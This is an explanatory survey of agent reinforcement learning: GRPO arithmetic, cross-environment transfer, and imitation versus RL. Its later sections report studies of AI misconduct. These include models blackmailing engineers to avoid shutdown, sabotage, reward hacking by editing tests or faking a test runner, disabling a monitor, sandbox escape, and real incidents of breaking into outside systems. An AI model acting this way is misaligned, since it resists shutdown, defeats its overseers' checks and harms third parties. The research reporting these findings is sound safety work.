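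Suppose an agent tries to fix the empty-date bug four times, and only the first run passes the tests. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The squared differences from the mean are 0.5625 for the first run and 0.0625 for each of the others. Their average is 0.1875, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.433.

| Run | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
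| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Training then makes the text of run 1 more likely and the text of the other runs less likely. For each token, it tries to increase this quantity:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

Here ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the agent made the attempt, and "clip" keeps that ratio within a narrow range. If ε is 0.2 and a token in run 1 had a probability of 0.30, raising it above 0.36 doesn't improve the objective. Many recipes also subtract a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

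When training scores each run against others in its group, every token in a run gets the same advantage, whether or not it helped. If a successful run searched the wrong directory before the right one, training reinforces both searches. Over many groups, the effects on habits that are equally common in good and bad runs roughly cancel out. If a harness accepts tool calls with stray fields, training could therefore leave the model with a habit of adding them.

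If all four runs in a group fail, or all four succeed, every reward equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from them. With groups of eight, an agent that solves a task 1 percent of the time will fail every attempt in about 92 percent of groups, so very hard tasks mostly waste computation.

Surge AI, which built the training tasks for Kimi K2.7 Code, found that a 122-billion-parameter model earned a reward on 16.8 percent of the training tasks in four attempts when only complete success counted. Giving partial credit for each requirement the model met raised that share to 82.7 percent.

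Tool results may also make training updates less stable. In small experiments in Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026), the most extreme probability ratios grew during training in text that followed a tool result, but not in other text. The averages that engineers usually monitor stayed flat. The experiments did not test the agents in new environments.

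### Why gains in training can cost performance elsewhere

The same parameters control an agent's behavior in every environment, so an update that helps in one can change what the agent does in another. The reward measures only what happens in the training environment. A penalty for moving away from the starting model gives some protection against unwanted changes elsewhere, but it applies only to text that comes up in training, and some training recipes leave it out.

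Any one environment also has regularities that an agent can adapt to. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) lists tool schemas, task templates and the way the grader reads an answer. Even when it isn't cheating, adapting to these raises the score without making the agent more skilled in general. Held-out tasks from the same environment won't reveal the problem, because they have the same regularities.

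In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of improvement. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models with GRPO in one of five text environments at a time, then tested them in all five. The table shows the changes in points for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Trained in | What the agent does there | Change there | Average change in the other four |
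|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Finds a product in an online shop | +57.9 | +4.7 |
| SearchQA | Answers questions with a search engine | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | Crafts items in a Minecraft-like game | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | Does household chores | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | Follows instructions in a grid world | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Reinforcement learning raised scores by an average of about 41 points in the training environment and 3.4 points in other environments. Improvements carried over much better to new tasks within the same environment. Training on only the easy WebShop tasks raised the model's score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

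Some skills carried over to new environments. Training in SearchQA raised the WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, because both environments reward good searching. Before training, the model pasted the whole shopping request into the search bar. Afterward, it searched for the key details.

BabyAI training had the opposite effect and cut the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues argue that the agent came to depend on BabyAI's list of available actions, which appears at every step, and so did badly in environments that don't provide one. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the same training raised the 3-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4.

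### Four environments at Meta

Liu and colleagues, most of them at Meta, ran a similar experiment in January 2026 and found that performance fell in nearly every case. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, and four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban and SciWorld. In Sokoban, the agent must push a box to a target on a small grid without getting it stuck. SciWorld resembles ALFWorld but is set in a laboratory, where the agent might have to test whether an unknown substance conducts electricity.

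Because the model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on expert runs from that environment, mixed with runs that an earlier version of the model had produced in ALFWorld and WebShop. They then trained it with GRPO in one environment at a time for 150 steps, and repeated each experiment three times. The table shows the percentage of tasks the model completed, averaged over its last four saved versions.

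| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

All twelve scores outside the training environment fell. This seems to contradict Xi and colleagues, who found that training in ALFWorld helped their model in WebShop. The models' prior practice may explain the difference. The Meta model had already practiced in three of the four environments, so it could lose skills there. The Qwen models had no such practice, so almost any training could teach them the basic routine of acting, reading the result and acting again.

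The size of the loss varied by training environment, and the environment's realism did not predict it. ALFWorld, which consists of household chores, is the most similar to SciWorld, yet training in it lowered the SciWorld score to 10.0. Training in Sokoban, a grid puzzle, lowered the score only to 13.0, and training in WebShop lowered it slightly less than Sokoban did.

### Two predictors of the damage

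Liu and colleagues propose that two properties of an environment predict how well an agent keeps its other skills. The first is how much information each state contains, measured in characters, where a state is the text the agent sees before it acts. The second is planning complexity, or how hard it is to put together a long series of steps that reaches the goal. They estimated this by averaging the number of steps over 128 runs per environment, counting every failed run as 50 steps.

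| Trained in | Characters per state | Average steps | Average loss in the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 2.2 points |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 3.7 points |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 4.7 points |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 6.7 points |

Training in the two environments that score well on both the information they present and the planning they require reduced performance in new environments the least. WebShop has long product pages but needs little planning, while ALFWorld needs more planning but describes its rooms briefly.

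The planning measure mostly reflects how often the model fails. The starting model solved 14.1 percent of Sokoban puzzles in the tests. If it did about as well in the 128 recorded runs, failures alone would account for 43 of the 44 steps in the average, and successful runs would have averaged about 7 steps, compared with 13 or 14 in ALFWorld. By that calculation, Sokoban counts as the most complex environment because the model was bad at it, even though its puzzles have short solutions.

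The results may also reflect how much each agent changed during training. When an agent usually fails, more of its GRPO groups contain only failures and provide no learning signal, so 150 steps of training change it less. It should then also forget less. Consistent with this, ALFWorld produced both the largest gain in training and the largest loss elsewhere.

Liu and colleagues checked for this by training longer in Sokoban and SciWorld. After 300 steps in Sokoban, the model had gained 68.4 points in that environment, compared with 60.6 in ALFWorld when trained there. Its average loss in other environments grew from 3.7 to 4.7 points, still less than the 6.7 points lost after ALFWorld training. After 240 steps in SciWorld, the average loss had grown from 2.2 to 4.0 points. The environment itself therefore seems to matter, but less than the original comparison suggests. The striking result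 about Sokoban and SciWorld also disappeared, as the Sokoban agent scored 9.7 in SciWorld after the longer training, about the same as the ALFWorld agent.

Liu and colleagues looked for predictors after seeing which environments did best, and they call this part of their evidence "indicative rather than conclusive". With only four environments, many unrelated properties would fit the ranking about as well. They also tested one small model and no coding tasks. Software repositories contain a lot of text, and working in them takes many dependent steps, so by these measures they should be good training environments, but the experiment can't confirm this.

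### Irrelevant detail, warm-up and reasoning

Changing an environment tests a predictor better than comparing different environments does. Liu and colleagues added irrelevant text to the states in about half of the training runs, without changing the tasks, actions or rewards. For example, they might add a rusty pan that the agent didn't need to a kitchen in ALFWorld, advertisements to a WebShop page, or a broken crate outside the walls of a Sokoban puzzle.

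They did this with two versions of the model, one with the supervised warm-up described above and one with only 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop. The table shows average scores outside the training environment. The averages for the version without the warm-up exclude SciWorld, where it could hardly do anything.

| Trained in | No warm-up: plain states | No warm-up: added detail | Warm-up: plain states | Warm-up: added detail |
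|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 14.6 | 17.5 | 16.8 | 17.9 |
| WebShop | 11.8 | 14.4 | 13.3 | 17.7 |
| Sokoban | 17.8 | 23.0 | 22.3 | 23.6 |

The average rose in all six cases, and in most of them the agent learned its training task about as well as before. But the added detail mainly reduced the loss in performance, since only one of the 15 individual scores behind these averages ended up above the starting model's.

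Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation that richer states improve robustness. The result could equally be explained by the agent learning to ignore text irrelevant to its goal. The distinction matters when designing an environment, because long states full of useful information would teach the agent less about ignoring irrelevant text. Too much irrelevant text makes a task hard to learn, so Liu and colleagues suggest adding it until training performance starts to drop.

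The supervised warm-up helped preserve the skills it covered. After training in Sokoban, the model's WebShop score fell from 34.4 to 15.0 percent without the warm-up, but only from 38.3 to 34.0 percent with it. The warm-up's WebShop examples came from the model's own earlier runs, including failures, so even unfiltered examples seem to have helped.

Skills outside the warm-up became more fragile, judging by Sokoban, the only environment the warm-up left out. Without the warm-up, training in WebShop or ALFWorld left the Sokoban score at 12.8 or 14.0 percent, slightly above where it started. With the warm-up, the score fell from 14.1 percent to 9.0 or 9.8. The differences are a few points in one environment, but they are a reason to make warm-up data as broad as possible.

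Step-by-step reasoning had a larger effect. After training in ALFWorld, the warmed-up model scored 30.5 percent in WebShop when it wrote out its reasoning before each action, but 1.0 percent when it trained and acted without reasoning. Most other scores in environments the model had not trained in were also lower without reasoning, although several Sokoban scores were higher.

Reasoning did not reliably help in the training environment. In Sokoban, the warmed-up model gained 60.7 points without reasoning and 35.7 with it. A model that doesn't reason may learn shortcuts that work well in only one environment. But the comparison has no score for the starting model without reasoning, so some of the collapse in WebShop may predate the reinforcement learning.

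### From office work to bug fixing

Training in several environments is another way to keep an agent from depending on a single one. In *LatentGym* (2026), agents trained on any three of four environments earned an average of 14 percent more reward in the fourth than their starting model did. Xi and colleagues found that their 7-billion-parameter model could also learn environments in sequence. After training in WebShop and then TextCraft, it scored 82.5 in TextCraft, while its WebShop score barely changed, from 86.5 to 86.3.

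In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) at Surge AI trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on a much broader collection of tasks. The 363 office tasks covered 27 categories, including spreadsheets, scheduling and web research. In one such task, the agent must compare a library's catalog with four reports on deliveries, damage, donations and discarded books, and write a list of corrections. A successful run usually takes 30 to 40 turns.

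In training, the model first imitated 3,000 successful runs by Kimi K2.6, because otherwise it rarely completed enough of a task to learn from its own attempts. It then learned from groups of eight attempts, using an algorithm closely related to GRPO. The reward for each attempt was the share of requirements it met.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 40 held-out office tasks | 10.0% | 27.5% |
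| Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| BFCL-V4 (calling functions correctly) | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 20.5% | 26.3% |

The improvement on SWE-bench Pro is surprising because the training included no software engineering tasks. It is also unlikely to be noise. Of the 731 tasks, the trained model solved 77 that the starting model had failed and, judging by the overall scores, failed about 35 that the starting model had solved. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven far less than once in a thousand comparisons. Mehta and colleagues also report a gain of 2.8 points on Terminal-Bench 2 from the same training, but that is only two or three of its 89 tasks.

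After training, the model ran the project's tests in 73.3 percent of its SWE-bench Pro attempts, up from 37.5 percent, and its changes added an average of 112 lines instead of 416. One task required a parser that kept the line endings in text. The starting model wrote this correctly, then found an old test that required the parser to remove line endings, and broke its solution to pass that test. The trained model identified the test as out of date.

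Ritchie and colleagues believe that long tasks teach an agent to set sensible intermediate goals, keep track of what it has learned and what was originally required, and check its work. Working in a repository requires the same skills. But their examples, like those in the Kimi K2.7 Code study, all come from tasks that only the trained model solved. Ritchie and colleagues also acknowledge that a general improvement in persistence or tool use could explain part of the gain.

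The imitation stage also makes the result harder to interpret. Kimi K2.6 is a capable agent, and imitating 3,000 of its runs could have taught the smaller model to test its work before reinforcement learning began. For SWE-bench Pro, Ritchie and colleagues compare only the starting model and the final one. On office tasks, Surge AI also examined the model between the two stages, and found that after imitation it often collected the right evidence but never wrote the required file, while after reinforcement learning it completed the task.

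Office work may also be closer to software work than it sounds. Surge AI's description of what appears to be the same collection includes terminal and command-line work, and mentions agents writing scripts to process spreadsheets. Practice with a shell would help on SWE-bench Pro even if no task involved fixing a bug. Surge AI says in its popular summary that none of the training tasks "involved coding", which is harder to defend than the paper's narrower claim about software engineering.

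Surge AI has a commercial interest in this result too, since it sells training data and RL environments, as its sales page *New Frontier data and RL environments, off the shelf* shows. Its earlier study, *EnterpriseGym Corecraft* (2026), also reports transfer, after training GLM 4.6 with GRPO in a single simulated company. The model gained 11.4 points on new tasks in that company and between 4.5 and 7.4 points on three outside tests of tool use. The case would be stronger if an independent team trained one copy of a model on office tasks and another on the same amount of software work.

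### The same tool in new subjects

Transfer should be easier if the agent keeps its tools and only the subject changes. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?* with a code interpreter, which runs Python written by the model and returns the output. They used reinforcement learning to teach two Qwen2.5 models to use the interpreter, using only mathematics problems, and then tested them on three sets of questions from a wider range of subjects, including physics, biology and business.

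| Model | No tool | Tool, no training | Tool, trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 44.7% | 38.7% | 53.2% |
| 32 billion parameters | 51.8% | 46.6% | 62.0% |

Without training, both models did worse with the interpreter than without it. After training on mathematics, they did better with it, in the other subjects too. For example, a model can use code to find the equilibrium pressures of a chemical reaction, much as it would to solve an equation.

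These averages don't separate better use of the tool from better mathematics, which also helps in chemistry and physics. Two of the three question sets also include mathematics. The tests consist of questions with short answers, so they provide little evidence of whether an agent could apply what it learned to a large codebase.

### Does imitation memorize and reinforcement learning generalize?

Surge AI used imitation and reinforcement learning together, but researchers have often treated them as competing methods. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) traces the slogan that imitation memorizes while reinforcement learning generalizes to a 2025 study by Chu and colleagues, who used synthetic tasks. DeepSWE-Preview seems to fit the slogan, since it was trained by reinforcement learning alone and kept its other coding skills better than models trained by imitation.

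The slogan combines two claims: that reinforcement learning makes a model forget less of what it could already do, and that it teaches skills that carry over better to new tasks.

The claim about forgetting has a plausible mechanism. Suppose a model writes 90 percent of its edits as patches and 10 percent as text replacements, and both work equally well. If it imitates a teacher that always uses replacements, it will move toward using them 100 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning gives both formats the same average reward, so it has no reason to change the mix. Researchers often measure such changes with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the new probability of each output y with the old one:

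KL = sum over y of new(y) × log(new(y) / old(y))

Complete imitation gives log(1 / 0.1), or about 2.3, while leaving the mix unchanged gives 0. If only replacements worked, reinforcement learning would have to move as far as imitation.

*Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) summarizes the evidence on forgetting from 2025. Shenfeld and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning forgot less than models trained by imitation at a similar level of new skill, and that forgetting rose with the KL divergence from the starting model. Howard Chen and colleagues attributed the advantage to the training data, because in reinforcement learning a model trains on its own attempts, which are already close to what it would normally write.

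Later experiments complicate this account. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) describes a small experiment in which two models moved almost exactly the same distance from their starting point, by a different measure. The model trained to imitate fixed examples kept 83 percent of its other abilities, while the model trained on its own answers, with guidance from a teacher model, kept 95 percent. The source of the data therefore mattered even when the distance was the same. A third model, trained by reinforcement learning, forgot almost nothing, but it also gained only 2.4 points on the mathematics it was learning.

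*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) describes a more controlled experiment, in which small models learned from a stronger teacher. The researchers separately varied whose attempts the models trained on, how the gap between model and teacher was measured, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate, so effects attributed to reinforcement learning in some earlier comparisons may have come from smaller updates. Training on their own attempts helped the models with harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle, but that advantage did not reliably last through later reinforcement learning.

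Whether reinforcement learning transfers better than imitation depends heavily on how much data each method gets. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on those twelve from 33.8 to 43.8. Training it to imitate one correct solution per problem worked about as well for mathematics but less well for the other twelve.

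But reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per problem. When Hou and colleagues trained the imitating model on as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000, it nearly caught up. When they added the roughly 98,000 incorrect attempts, it did about as well as reinforcement learning. The larger sets contained more of the rare solution methods, which the model then used more often on other subjects. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) had already argued that imitation can match reinforcement learning if the data are suitable.

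Imitation worked best when the model trained on a mixture of solutions, and it then outperformed reinforcement learning. But 90 percent of that mixture came from the model that Hou and colleagues had already trained by reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that a model can learn transferable skills by copying good examples, but developers would still need reinforcement learning to produce most of those examples.

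Answer formats probably distort this comparison, as they did with the models trained on bug fixing. On MMLU-Pro, which offers up to ten options per question, the starting model scored 9.2 percent and the reinforcement learning model 45.7. The model that imitated Qwen3-14B, a larger model, scored 1.1 percent. That is far below chance, so it must often have answered in a form that the scoring software couldn't read. MMLU-Pro accounts for about 3 of the 10 points that reinforcement learning added to the average.

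All of these comparisons use questions with a single answer. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about agents. Wu, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to plan trips with tools for finding flights, hotels and the like, first by having them imitate 1,198 successful runs and then with GRPO. They also tested the models on seven sets of factual questions with a Wikipedia search tool. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model when trained with four different rewards.

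| Training | Trips planned successfully | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 18.1% |
| Imitation | 19.7% | 41.9% |
| Then GRPO, with credit for each rule met | 62.8% | 36.7% |
| Then GRPO, with credit only for complete sets of rules | 58.9% | 42.9% |
| Then GRPO, with credit only for complete success | 60.9% | 38.7% |
| Then GRPO, moving from partial credit to complete success | 57.0% | 41.1% |

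Imitation training more than doubled the model's score on questions unrelated to travel, probably because it taught the model how to call tools and use the results. Reinforcement learning then tripled the model's success at planning trips but lowered its score on factual questions with three of the four rewards. The most detailed reward produced the best trip planning but the lowest scores outside travel. In the smaller models, which had learned less from imitation, reinforcement learning with GRPO raised scores outside travel with every reward.

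## How agents conduct themselves in situations their training did not cover

In most of the failures described so far, the agent lacked the ability to do something, such as write Brainfuck, find its way around a disguised repository or produce a tool call that the harness would accept. But an agent can also remain fully capable in a new situation and do harm by applying a habit that was harmless in training. Suppose an agent has learned in disposable containers that the quickest way past a failing test is to delete the database and rebuild it. If it runs the same commands on a company's live database, they will work just as well, but they will also destroy the customer records.

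A resolve rate doesn't measure an agent's conduct, since the agent that wiped the database may have passed every test. Greater capability usually helps an agent cope with an unfamiliar language, but it also makes a habit more dangerous when the agent applies it in the wrong situation.

### Refusals after training on harmless tasks

Agent training could make a model worse at refusing harmful requests even if every training example is harmless. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned five models on ordinary coding tasks, then tested them on RedCode-Exec, a set of harmful coding tasks such as deleting critical system files. Three of the models are small and open. The other two, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are commercial models now well behind the frontier. The last column is the remainder, which should be mostly failed attempts.

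| Model | Harmful tasks carried out | Refused | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% | 41.5% → 31.3% |
| GLM-4-9B | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% | 23.0% → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% | 35.7% → 10.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% | 29.9% → 21.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% | 29.9% → 19.0% |

All five models carried out more harmful tasks after training, partly because they had become more competent. Qwen2.5-7B's completion rate on these tasks rose by 28 points, while its refusal rate fell by only 3. It rarely refused even before training, so the rise came mostly from failing less often. In Gemini and GLM, most of the increase can be attributed to fewer refusals.

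Hahm and colleagues also trained the three open models on web browsing and found that the models then carried out at least twice as many harmful web tasks as before. Llama refused far fewer of these tasks, but GLM and Qwen refused slightly more, which doesn't fit the paper's summary that refusals consistently fell. The percentages imply that there were only 63 tasks, so GLM refused one more task than before and Qwen refused six more.

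Training seems to reduce refusals partly by changing how the model begins its responses. Before training, every refusal Llama gave on the web tasks started with "I cannot". After training, it was much more likely to start with an action. When Hahm and colleagues forced the trained model to begin with "I can't", it refused all the harmful web tasks, so it had not lost the ability to refuse. It also completed fewer than half as many harmless ones. In the coding tests, the same opening raised refusals only from 2.6 to 11.1 percent. Opening phrases found by an automated search worked much better and reduced performance on harmless tasks by less than 2 percent.

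### Safety training that was almost all chat

Frontier models get much more safety training than this, but it may not cover agentic work. In 2025 Anthropic tested models in fictional workplaces where the model, acting on its own with tools, learned that it would soon be shut down and found a way to prevent this, such as blackmailing an engineer. Claude 4 models sometimes used it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) investigates the cause and looks for remedies that would work beyond this test.

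Researchers considered three possible causes of Claude 4's misbehavior in agentic scenarios. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded the wrong behavior, other training might have produced it as a side effect, or safety training might not have covered such scenarios. They settled on the third explanation, because nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was chat without tools. They think that in an unfamiliar agentic scenario, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story, and acts as AIs in such stories tend to act. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

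Kutasov and colleagues tested a remedy that kept the harmful requests in the chat training exercises but changed the text around them. The original exercises had little or no standing instruction. The new versions had longer, more varied instructions and definitions of tools that were never useful for the task. A model trained on a mixture that included the new versions improved faster in the agentic tests. The model may have learned earlier to be careful only in prompts that looked like plain chat, and the tool definitions may have broken that association. Because the researchers changed the tools and the instructions together, we can't tell which mattered. The size of the effect is also unclear, since they describe it as substantial in their introduction and as small but significant in their results section.

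They also trained Claude Sonnet 4 directly on scenarios like the tests. The table shows how often it misbehaved afterward, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training | Tokens | Misbehaved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
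| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on ten thousand examples of the right action in situations close to the target one barely helped, but examples in which the AI also gave good reasons for its action helped a great deal. To produce these, the researchers gave Claude extra instructions about honesty, norms and human oversight when it wrote its answers, then removed those instructions before training.

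The advice data looks least like the test. The dilemma belongs to the user, who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and Claude only talks it through. There are no tools and nothing for the model to do. Yet this data matched the best result from the similar scenarios with about a twenty-eighth of the text. (The introduction reports a rate of zero, but a later comparison implies about 1 percent.)

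In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. Without that step the rate was 19 percent, hardly better than with no training, so the subject of the conversations was not enough by itself.

The model trained on advice did best on a broader automated assessment, while training on scenarios similar to the test did not reduce misbehavior there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern after release. Anthropic had trained it on scenarios like the test, and its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Training on scenarios close to a test can therefore make the test useless for predicting misbehavior in other situations.

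The remedies are better supported than the explanation of the cause. Kutasov and colleagues argue that ordinary training was not to blame, partly because good conduct lasted, and even improved, through later reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning used only environments that target harmlessness, so it gives little evidence of how training on thousands of coding tasks that reward passing the tests might affect conduct. They acknowledge that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage it.

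Anthropic has since described new failures in other scenarios, where agents in simulated deployments altered records, hid a code change or mislabeled a transcript.

### Explaining the rules before showing examples

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea on open models in *Model Spec Midtraining*. A model spec is a document, like Claude's constitution, that sets out how a model should behave. Li and colleagues generated many documents discussing such a spec and trained the models on these documents after pretraining, before any training on example conversations.

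A toy experiment shows why the order of training might matter. Researchers gave two copies of Llama-3.1-8B different documents. One set attributed a taste in cheese to a liking for affordable things, and the other attributed it to a liking for American things. Both copies then trained on identical conversations that preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper items in art and transportation, and the second took more pro-American political positions. The conversations were compatible with either value, and the documents determined which one the model applied to new subjects.

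In the more serious test, the model acted as a company's email agent and discovered that it might be replaced. Its training conversations were single exchanges without tools.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved | Qwen3-32B misbehaved |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The setting was new to these models, but the subject was less so because Li and colleagues wrote the spec to give guidance on self-preservation and protecting one's goals, which the test measures. The advantage from the documents also depended on how much data the models had. With up to 80,000 example conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero with or without the documents.

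Qwen2.5-32B sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful action. It did this 20 percent of the time after training on a spec that only listed the rules, 12 percent when the spec broke each rule into more detailed ones, and 2 percent when the spec explained the reasons behind the rules.

### How far learned cheating spreads

Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as editing the tests instead of fixing the bug. An agent that learns this in training might do it only on similar tasks, cheat on any scored task, or become harmful in ways unrelated to scores.

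In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found the widest effects. They took a pretrained model, taught it about reward hacks through synthetic documents or prompts, and then trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic had used in production. The model learned to cheat in those environments. It also sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims, although training had not rewarded any of these other behaviors.

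In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, without the documents. They put the models in varied coding environments where cheating was possible and let them discover the cheats for themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before cheating. In one environment, meant to require a different trick for each problem, it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

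Both models then cheated more often in environments they had not trained in, including a chess test and tasks that honest work could not solve. But the cheating generalized unevenly. In a maze task, the model could have found and exploited the file that calculated its reward. It did so the few times it looked, but usually it tried the first trick it came up with and stopped. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks and some readiness to use them, but not a strong general drive to maximize reward.

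The researchers found almost no wider misalignment. Misalignment scores stayed near zero on the six tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used, except that Kimi sometimes disabled a monitor, which it had also done before training. The researchers also tried to provoke wider misalignment by telling the model during training that cheating was evil and that it must never cheat. Cheating dropped briefly and then recovered, and the model's conduct elsewhere did not change.

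How readily cheating spreads to new exploits also depends on the model family. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS-20b each found about 35 percent of them. When it didn't, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 percent. These models learned to cheat by imitating examples, but smaller Qwen 3 models were also slow to learn it through reinforcement learning.

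### Why these studies disagree

A team at the UK government's AI Security Institute had already tried to reproduce the Anthropic result with open models. Yudelson and Ivanov summarize that work and place it between the other two.

| Study | Models | How they learned the cheats | Wider misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | A pretrained Anthropic model | Documents or prompts, then reinforcement learning | Strong |
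| UK AI Security Institute | Olmo-3 and GPT-OSS | Documents or prompts, then reinforcement learning | Inconsistent |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b | Reinforcement learning alone | Almost none |

The documents are an obvious possible cause of the wider misalignment. A model that has read about reward hacking as a single, named kind of misconduct may come to see itself as the sort of AI that does it, whereas a model that finds the tricks by chance may learn them only as techniques. However, the Anthropic team and the UK institute also saw wider misalignment when they used prompts and no documents, so this explanation holds only if a prompt that describes the cheats can have the same effect.

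The choice of model can't be the full explanation either, because Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS both became broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them to imitate bad examples. But MacDiarmid and colleagues started with a model fresh from pretraining, while Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS were finished models. A reader of Yudelson and Ivanov's post suggested that earlier safety training may have led these models to separate cheating on a test from being malicious. That would fit MacDiarmid and colleagues' finding that varied safety training reduced the wider effects.

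Yudelson and Ivanov may also have trained too little. They had trouble finding good settings for Kimi, and GPT-OSS began to produce random text late in its run. On the other hand, published results may overstate how often this kind of training produces wider misalignment, since another reader reported that several private attempts had failed and were never published.

A further experiment suggests that the disagreement is partly about what counts as wider misalignment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training an Opus-class model on 80 real environments that earlier models had cheated in or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems, and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. This is as harmful as anything in the 2025 study, but the model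 seems to have done it for a score. The tests in which Yudelson and Ivanov found little misconduct mostly offered no obvious score, so they would miss an agent that is dangerous only when it can gain one. Anthropic's model is also much stronger, and its environments were more realistic.

OpenAI notes that training checkpoints of several untampered frontier models also reason, unprompted, about what their grader will reward.

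### Agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and published a much longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In every case, the model was doing a hacking exercise built by the same outside partner, with the usual safeguards against hacking turned off. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

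Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. It later decided it had given too much weight to the models' stated beliefs. In its September analysis, it identified two faults: biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of the task.

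The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software that outside systems then installed. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of the model the tool results from that run, one at a time, and the copies classified 79 percent of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, only about 1 percent of the model's actions were followed by a clear statement that the systems were real. The difference suggests that the model was able to recognize the evidence.

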